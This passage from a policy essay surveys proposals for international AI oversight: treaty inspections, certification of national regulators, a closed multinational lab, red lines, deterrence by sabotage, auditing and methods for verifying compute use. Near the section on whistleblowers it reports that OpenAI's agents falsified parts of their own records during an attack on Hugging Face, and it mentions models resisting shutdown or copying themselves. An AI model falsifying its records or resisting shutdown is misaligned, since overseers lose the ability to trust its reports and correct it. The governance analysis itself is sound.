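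Between the two main powers, the draft therefore works more like the arms control treaties of the Cold War than like the IAEA. No higher authority ruled on whether the United States and the Soviet Union were complying with those treaties. Each watched the other and could withdraw if it caught the other cheating. Scher and colleagues expect the same of the United States and China, and would let each run an independent verification effort using its own intelligence services.

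This is realistic because neither country is likely to let the other, or a group of smaller countries, overrule it on AI. Other governments may still find it hard to accept. A Chinese inspector could stop a French company's training run, an American could stop a Brazilian one, and neither France nor Brazil would have a vote on the Council unless the two founders let them in. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a similar privilege, but it does not let them decide which software a foreign company may develop.

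The draft lets the head of the agency change the compute limits immediately for 30 days if a delay would be a security risk. After that, the Council has to approve the change. The EU has no equally quick way to lower its threshold.

### Who would hold the secrets?

The agency would know where its members' AI chips are and could examine the code and data behind every monitored training run, as well as the resulting models. To protect this information, Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site, require the agency to log access to sensitive data, and allow challenge inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

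However, another article requires the agency to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering it. If the French company's training code ended up in the agency's files, both governments would be entitled to it. The agency would need a clear rule that lets inspectors look at commercial secrets but forbids copying them into its records. Even then, Chinese and American companies would worry about showing their best methods to a rival government's inspectors.

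The register could also become a list of targets, as Iran fears with its nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in fewer declared sites, partly because these are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. China and America would each have to trust the other to use the list only against a forbidden project.

Scher and colleagues admit that information could leak, that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI and deprive people of some benefits, and that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter rules later. But a slow start has a drawback, because the draft mainly controls training and assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research. That assumption was fair in August 2025 but is weaker now. If models can do much of this research themselves,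 inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which is harder.

### Who revived the idea in 2026?

Altman returned to the subject at the New Delhi summit on February 19, 2026, saying the world "urgently" needed safeguards like those for other powerful technologies. He warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin" (Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026)). He suggested an organisation similar to the IAEA to coordinate these efforts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026) also reported the comparison.

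Altman wanted the body to be able to respond quickly as risks changed, a reasonable request given how long the IAEA took to develop (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026)). But "coordinate" is much weaker than "inspect" and "require audits", the terms in OpenAI's 2023 post. Daily Sabah notes that a year before the summit, Altman had warned that overly tight regulation could hold America back in the AI race. He may still want inspectors, but he does not seem to have asked for them in New Delhi.

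In September Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to succeed Guterres, went further, at least in tone. She told AFP that the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons (Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). She said a third world war would be more dangerous than earlier wars because it would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons. She also called for the United States and China to agree on AI's future and work together instead of competing, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

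A-Baki did not describe an agency or its powers in these remarks. She acknowledged that the Security Council's paralysis is a problem but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto. She stressed her friendship with President Trump, which could be useful because his administration rejects global governance of AI.

Guterres now uses broader language than he did in 2023. Xinhua reported that in November he compared AI with aviation and medicine as well as nuclear energy. He argued that people trust these technologies because governments held their makers to account. An aviation-style system could leave inspections to national regulators, so the comparison is not necessarily a call for international inspectors.

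His successor might take a very different view. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke against global control of AI in July. He and A-Baki were both still in the race on November 5, when Grossi came second in an informal vote, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026). By November 30 Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica, was leading with 11 of the Security Council's 15 votes, but two permanent members opposed her and either could block her appointment (Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026)).

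## What other institutions have been proposed?

Most proposals for AI institutions do not involve nuclear-style inspectors. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies and found seven kinds of work such a body might do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already reduced the options to four models. Its co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies these institutions would affect.

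| Model | Job | Precedent | Closest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they do | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Several bodies write standards, but none inspects |
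| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | The global fund for AI that Guterres announced in July |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European physics laboratory | The network of AI safety institutes, which has no shared laboratory |

### Sharing AI and safety research

The Collaborative would pool money from governments and development programmes to provide advanced AI to people the market serves badly, such as speakers of languages that few models handle well. Ho and colleagues also suggest rewarding countries that accept stricter rules with membership. An AI agency might then be able to offer membership in exchange for inspections, as Eisenhower could offer reactors. Members could also use the shared models to find and fix security holes in their power grids and hospitals.

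Unlike a vaccine from Gavi, an AI model can be used as a weapon. One that can find a hospital's security holes can also help someone break in, so the Collaborative would have to choose its members more carefully as its models became more useful. Many poorer countries also lack the electricity, internet access and trained staff to use advanced AI, and Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative would be the best way to spend development money.

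The AI Safety Project would give safety researchers large computers and access to companies' models. The case for it is that safety research helps everyone, including a company's competitors, so companies probably do too little of it. But some of this research requires a model's weights, which developers are afraid of losing. The project might also hire safety staff away from the companies that most need them, though Ho and colleagues think researchers could work for both.

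Maas and Villalobos cite another objection, from Kaushik and Korda, that the Manhattan Project had a single goal while AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. This is a good argument against a crash programme with one director, but a weaker one against a shared laboratory like CERN, where separate teams use the same accelerator and check each other's results.

### Warning other countries about an accident

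Maas and Villalobos found relatively few proposals for an international body that would deal with emergencies, but they suggest some precedents. One is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention requires a government to tell other countries what happened, when and where, if radiation from an accident might reach them.

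An AI version could require governments to pass on developers' incident reports in the same way. This would only work if national laws required developers to report incidents to their governments. Australia recently proposed making companies report rogue AI incidents, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026).

Other proposals would give the international body more responsibilities. Gutierrez suggests alerts about dangerous AI systems, modelled on Interpol's "red notices" for wanted people, with an arbitration board to hear developers' complaints. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman propose a Geotechnology Stability Board that could also block uploads of highly dangerous models.

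Maas and Villalobos warn that a response could come too late if a dangerous system is already in use. Still, a duty to warn is probably the easiest of these ideas to agree on, because a country could accept it without changing how it regulates AI.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would audit governments and leave them to inspect companies. It would cover all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence.

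The idea comes mainly from aviation. ICAO, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Other countries put pressure on those that fall short. The FAA, for instance, runs its own checks on foreign regulators and downgraded Mexico's in 2021. Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating more than two years later.

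For AI, members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from a country without a certificate, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. To get a certificate, a country might have to write these trade bans into its own law. The penalty for a failed audit would then be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its law first. With the IAEA, by contrast, a violator faces few consequences unless the Security Council agrees to act.

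Only a country's own regulators would examine its companies' code and training methods, unless the country asked the organisation for help. This avoids much of the problem with MIRI's draft treaty, under which China and the United States would send inspectors into each other's data centres.

### How would an exporting country get its certificate?

Suppose that Malaysia joins, and that a Malaysian company wants to sell hospital scanners in Germany with an AI model that it has trained itself. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that the organisation could require, and Malaysia puts them all into law:

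- a licence for each model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP;
- a licence for companies that use more than a certain amount of compute for training;
- a licence for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which must turn away unlicensed customers.

The company's model is above the threshold. Before training starts, the company tells the Malaysian regulator which data, methods and computers it will use, and either the company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. Malaysia has few specialists who can check this work, so it asks the international organisation to monitor its companies as a paid or subsidised service. Malaysia still decides on any punishment.

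Auditors then examine the regulator. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by the same team, a country can fail the audit if its rules are too lax or it doesn't enforce them. Malaysia's rules are strict enough, but the auditors find that officials ignored two reports of unlicensed training at another company, so Malaysia loses its certificate.

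Germany has to stop importing the scanners, even though their manufacturer followed every rule. This is unfair to the company, but it gives every Malaysian exporter a reason to demand a better regulator. The organisation also sends experts to train the regulator's staff. After an audit in 2016, ICAO arranged for specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to give Kyrgyzstan similar help. Once the regulator improves, Malaysia gets its certificate back and the exports resume.

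### Would trade bans work on the United States?

Trager and colleagues point to the record of similar systems. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

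AI is also harder to stop at a border than an airliner. A customs officer could find out which model runs inside a scanner, but not whether the engineers used a forbidden model to design it. Under the suggested thresholds, a data centre just small enough to avoid a licence could still train a model that needs one. At the speed assumed for the Norwegian data centre, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days. The regulator would have to rely on the developer to declare the model.

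The biggest difficulty is the United States, which would probably fail an audit today because it has no binding federal rules on frontier models. Other members would have to give up ChatGPT and Claude or exempt the country that matters most. Malaysia needs access to foreign markets much more than the United States does. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a country with an important market left, other members might drop their automatic trade bans.

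They recognise that the great powers agree less about AI than about aviation, and may want to use the organisation to learn each other's secrets. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the international threshold would need to change, but the US government would hardly want to explain why. The organisation might therefore have to accept some standards without seeing the evidence for them. The design seems more promising for the many countries that buy AI or build less advanced models than for the two leading countries.

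### Should there be a CERN for AI?

Governments could also build advanced AI together. Several proposals call for a "CERN for AI", but they differ on what it would be. Maas and Villalobos describe one from Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, in which participants would freely share data and knowledge. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, wants allied democracies to build a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips.

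Such a laboratory would give universities and smaller countries access to powerful AI without depending on a few companies. But publishing its work would also help people who wanted to misuse it. And if companies carried on as before, the laboratory would add another competitor to the race to develop AI.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose solving both problems by closing the laboratory to outsiders and banning everyone else from building advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Member countries would make cloud companies block any outside training run above 10^24 FLOP and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about twenty times that limit.

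MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people could understand and control. It would build something more capable only after showing that the previous step was safe. Its first products would be narrow tools for science and medicine, which all members would share. The ban would not affect other narrow systems, such as software that detects fraud.

The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet. Scientists would face background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

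MAGIC is attractive because researchers could spend five years on a safety problem without worrying that a competitor would release something first. *Taking control* (2023), a related set of proposals, also presents MAGIC as a way to bring the most dangerous AI under democratic oversight.

However, whoever controlled MAGIC would have the world's most powerful technology and no competitors. Howard, a critic cited in Maas and Villalobos's review, argues that central control of frontier AI favours those who are already powerful, along with anyone willing to steal a model, and could make societies less free. The secrecy would make this worse, because voters and journalists could not oversee a laboratory whose staff face prison for talking about their work. Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join, but expect only some members' scientists to be admitted to the most sensitive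 research. A country could therefore give up its own AI industry and still not know what the laboratory was doing.

They acknowledge other drawbacks. A single laboratory might produce fewer ideas than many competing ones, so they consider a network of up to ten instead. A better method for small models might also make large ones more dangerous if it leaked. They do not discuss how to persuade governments to agree to any of this, which is a big omission because companies have now built many models far above the limit and more than a billion people use AI.

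### Agreeing on what AI must never do

Governments could agree to ban a few things without settling how to regulate everything else. In September 2025 about 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of several AI companies, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Suggested red lines include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance.

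The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and governments have not agreed on a set of red lines, though they have made some progress on one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That was comparatively easy, since neither leader had to regulate a company or admit an inspector. A ban on mass surveillance would be harder to agree on, because some of the governments that would have to sign it practise mass surveillance.

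Red lines about what a model can do are also hard to define. For example, the call suggests forbidding systems that can copy themselves without permission. Britain's institute already tests models for the skills needed to do this, but governments would have to decide what score crosses the line and who runs the test.

A separate statement from October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed it when it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Unlike most red lines, this one has conditions for lifting it. But scientific consensus rarely has a clear date, so some institution would have to judge whether scientists had reached it.

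### Could countries deter each other instead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that the great powers may restrain each other without an agency. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

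The center's AI Safety Newsletter explains the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence. It could use the system to overpower China, or it could lose control of the system and endanger every country. China is in danger either way, so it has good reason to sabotage the project, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead. If both governments understand this, neither should try to race ahead.

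Sabotage could escalate from spying and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The plan has two other parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness, because deterrence between governments would not stop a terrorist from using AI to make a virus.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage does not require a treaty or trust between rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone plans for it, so governments should try to make it more stable.

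Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* summarises objections from critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Rivals may not be able to see how far a project has got, they have not agreed on what would justify an attack, and an attack could escalate into a war. A government can see incoming nuclear missiles, but it would have to guess whether a training run in another country was about to produce superintelligence, and if it guessed wrong, it might bomb a data centre that was training an ordinary chatbot.

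An attack might also fail, because the developer could keep a copy of the model elsewhere. Inspectors could then lose track of whatever survived, as they did in Iran.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments will consider sabotage. I think this is a reason to want inspections, because a government that can check what its rival is doing has less need to attack based on a guess. No country would bomb OpenAI to protect Hugging Face, so deterrence would also do little about accidents like the one in July 2026.

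### Licences and auditors at home

Some proposed institutions would operate within a single country. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model, much as Boeing needs approval for a new airliner. The regulator could then stop a dangerous model before it did harm.

No accepted test proves a model safe. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. Testing has improved since then, but a licence might still give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. A regulator could more reliably require things it can check, such as good security, complete logs and a working way to shut the model down.

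Independent auditors could do some of this checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period. At the highest, auditors would check continuously and use methods that should work even if someone tried to deceive them. Even the best outside assessments of AI companies currently fall short of the norm in older industries, where auditors draw extensively on private information.

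Someone also has to pay the auditors, and the White House accord lets each company choose its own. A similar arrangement went wrong in accounting, where Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from the company for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that an assessor would not depend on the company it was assessing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start the fund. The companies would then need to give up control over who receives the money, because otherwise they could still together favour lenient assessors.

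In September 2026 more than 100 experts, including Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum asking every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside the company. According to *Human Resources Director*, the signatories said evaluators should have the same access as senior employees, full control over what they publish and protection from retaliation, and their pay must not depend on their findings.

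These conditions would have made a difference at OpenAI that summer, when outside investigators came only after the attack. Evaluators already inside might have questioned the June 27 decision to let the test continue. They could not have ordered OpenAI to stop it, though, and the letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other kinds of oversight.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

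Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a regulator that could order a stop. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Casar said advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", Common Dreams reported.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had clear safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face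 the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them.

Making a pause the default has the practical advantage that companies would want the department to start work quickly. Companies usually gain when a regulator is slow to write rules, but under this bill they could not resume advanced development until the rules existed. The pause could still be long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, and writing its main rules took longer.

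The definition of superintelligence may be the bill's weakest point. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the usual meaning, and a court could decide that it already covers some models on sale in December 2026. The department would then have to destroy products that companies and hospitals rely on. A second part of the definition covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This is closer to what the sponsors seem to fear, but nobody could safely test for it directly.

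When Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligent AI, its full text was not public and its support in Congress was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls as one tool. Other governments would presumably ask for proof that American companies had also stopped developing it.

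## Could an agency check that states keep an agreement on AI?

An inspection agency could probably find most of the world's largest AI data centres today, but it would struggle to prove what the computers inside were doing. Two studies from July 2025 examine how governments could check this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assesses more than 20 methods, drawing on interviews with 18 experts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which kinds of agreement governments could verify. Both conclude that governments could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but engineers have yet to build and test much of the equipment needed.

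Under the system that Baker and colleagues describe, companies or governments would declare which AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declarations were accurate and complete. Both checks have to work, as the IAEA learned in Iraq, because even perfect records from every known data centre would not reveal a secret one.

### Finding the chips

Chips are the most practical thing to count, because algorithms and data take up hardly any space and electricity has many other uses. An agency could extend the kind of register in MIRI's draft to follow each chip from factory to destruction, and inspectors could check the register by visiting a random sample of chips. Chips that companies bought before the register existed would be harder to trace, though Baker and colleagues think officials could still find many of them.

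Software could do some of this checking from a distance. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 km of the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes this method as feasible and relatively cheap. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by CSET at Georgetown University in September 2026, is more cautious. It concludes that the cost would be manageable but not trivial, and that the method has significant shortcomings, so inspectors would have to follow up its leads in person.

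Both studies are about enforcing American export controls, but a treaty agency would need much the same information. American officials have already tried a cruder method, hiding trackers in some server shipments to build cases against suspected smugglers, as Crouse (2025) reported in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. Officials also need enough staff to act on what they learn. The US agency that enforces the export controls has very few resources for catching smugglers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

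A chip's location may also reveal little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. A treaty agency might manage with occasional checks, but it would still have to find out who was using the chip and what for.

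Satellite images can help find large data centres, especially infrared images, which show heat. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to other methods because the images cannot show what a data centre is computing. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites that the images reveal. They could also check a building's design during construction, as the IAEA does, so that they know about every room. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through the IAEA's tools one by one to see what AI inspectors could learn from them.

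### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a forbidden model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a method that later studies build on. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind built in 2022.) The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the company keeps enough information about the training run to prove how it produced those weights. An inspector can then start from one snapshot, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot.

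Inspectors could check a company's record of a training run by repeating a small part of the run. Suppose the company divides 100 days of training into 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes each, and a tenth of the segments in its record are false. If inspectors re-run 30 segments at random, they have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of picking at least one false segment, while repeating only 0.3% of the training. If just 1% of the segments were false, they would need to re-run about 300 for a similar chance. They would also need good tests for telling false segments from genuine ones, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop some of these.

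Re-running checks only the work a company has declared. To detect undeclared work, inspectors could measure how much electricity the chips draw and compare it with what the declared work should need. Devices on the connections between chips could also record a random sample of the data passing through. Companies could fit both kinds of equipment in existing data centres. Precise measurements might require one device for every chip, and so millions of them, while one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. As with plutonium, small errors matter more at large sites, since an error of 1% in a data centre with 100,000 chips amounts to 1,000 chips.

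Security features inside the chips could give the most complete picture, because each chip would sign a record of the code and data it had used. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without revealing it to each other. Harack and colleagues think these chips could allow checks to start fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions would withstand a determined government. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in this kind of security technology from Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

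### Would staff report a violation?

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might tell an inspector about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A formal programme could show employees some of their employer's declarations and offer rewards for reporting false ones. It could arrange regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would matter most where governments punish people who speak out. Inspectors could also interview staff who had not come forward.

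The two studies disagree about how far an agreement could rely on this. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services as three of their six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement, but they admit that nobody knows how reliable these layers would be. Harack and colleagues consider information from staff quick to arrange and useful as a second check, but too unreliable to be the main one.

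Their caution looks more justified as AI agents take over more of the work, because fewer people will know what a company is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train these agents to report violations too. An agency could not rely on that yet, because OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their own records in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How long would it take?

Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks on chip exports that officials could put in place within about a year. Methods that reveal what a chip is computing will take longer.

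| Method | What it could show | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Where large data centres are | Governments already use both for other purposes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Soon, with little preparation |
| Chip registers, location checks and inspections | Where chips are and who owns them | About a year for some export checks; longer for a worldwide register |
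| Sensors and network devices outside the chips | Whether the chips do only the declared work | Perhaps several months of focused effort to build and install, according to Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems |
| Re-running parts of a training record | Whether a declared run is genuine | After more research, and once there are computers that both sides trust |
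| New security features inside chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Several years, because companies must first replace many of their chips |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so five years after starting serious work on it. They judged that a shared system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies was not yet possible either, and rated it a "maybe" after five years of such work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware approaches to verification, about the price of 140 H100 chips, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for related research in 2025.

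### How many chips does a frontier model need?

Almost all of these methods work best on large projects, so an agency's prospects depend on how large a dangerous project has to be. Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100 using 16-bit numbers, and assume that it runs at 40% of that speed in practice. (This is slower than the Norwegian data centre in the earlier example, which used 8-bit numbers.) A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need:

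- 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day
- 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $900 million. They would draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. An agency would have a good chance of noticing a site like that.

It might not stay that large for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same capability would take a 36th of the compute after two years, or about 800 chips for 100 days. MIRI's draft treaty relied on a slower estimate, equivalent to threefold a year.

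| Time from now | Chips needed if algorithms improve threefold a year | Chips needed if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 year | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 years | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 years | 1,100 | 130 |

Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If the computing needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 29,000 chips now would need only about 800 in two years, which is below that range. Faster chips would make this happen sooner.

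Anthropic's models have already made a 10^26 threshold look too high. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that some of them had advanced the frontier and that some took much less than 10^26, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute.

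The disclosure is certainly a problem for rules that apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is less of a problem for inspections of large data centres, because a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still need more than 14,000 of these chips for 100 days. The disclosure also covers only "most" models, and another user pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies run many experiments before they train a model for release, so an agency could watch a company's total use of compute as well as its largest run.

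Governments could also lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP, although McCandlish thinks this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it trains its models more efficiently. But at sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. An agency would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would extend the rules to more companies, universities and ordinary uses of AI.

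Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced AI at any given time, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or large experiments on algorithms. These restrictions would have serious drawbacks, and the research ban in MIRI's draft shows how strict they might have to be.

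### What does a compute threshold miss?

A model can improve after its main training run. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. California's law counts the compute for this later training, and an international agreement could do the same. But a developer may also make a finished model more capable by giving it better instructions or tools, which takes very little compute, so an agency would need to test what models can do as well as count the compute used to train them.

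OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different kind of limit, based on "pretraining loss". This measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. An improvement in pretraining algorithms would show up in the loss even if compute stayed the same. However, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

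Training limits also don't cover how many copies of a model a company runs, for example to do AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log all their computing work and publish how they divide it. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They do not think ordinary company logs are good enough to verify this, but argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

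That would be accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%. It would not rule out a secret training run, since 6% of a 500,000-chip company's compute is equivalent to 30,000 chips, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The other methods would still have to rule that out. Anthropic has started to publish such figures about itself, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators working at its offices will check them.

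Open-weight models are even harder to control. Harack and colleagues estimate that the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create, but that someone can modify a released one for a few thousand dollars on ordinary hardware. No agency could watch every computer that can do this without invading people's privacy, so it would have to check these models before release.

Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres, as Google has done with Gemini. An inspector who looked at each site separately might see only medium-sized projects. Harack and colleagues assume that splitting a run will become easy, so in their plans inspectors also visit smaller data centres and check whether work at different sites belongs to the same model. A chip register and a whistleblower programme would help, because neither depends on all the chips being in one building. But the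 agency would need many more inspectors than if it had to check only a few dozen large sites.

### Can inspectors check a model without taking its secrets?

A frontier model's weights, code and data are very valuable to competitors and foreign spies. The more a country reveals to prove that it is keeping an agreement, the less secure it may feel, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. In MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would examine code and data directly. Some newer designs would have computers do most of the inspection.

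One design is a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors supply the computers, so they know nobody has tampered with the tests. The company or country under inspection controls the room around the computers and limits what information can leave. It might release only a "pass" or "fail", so the inspectors would learn what they need to know without seeing the model.

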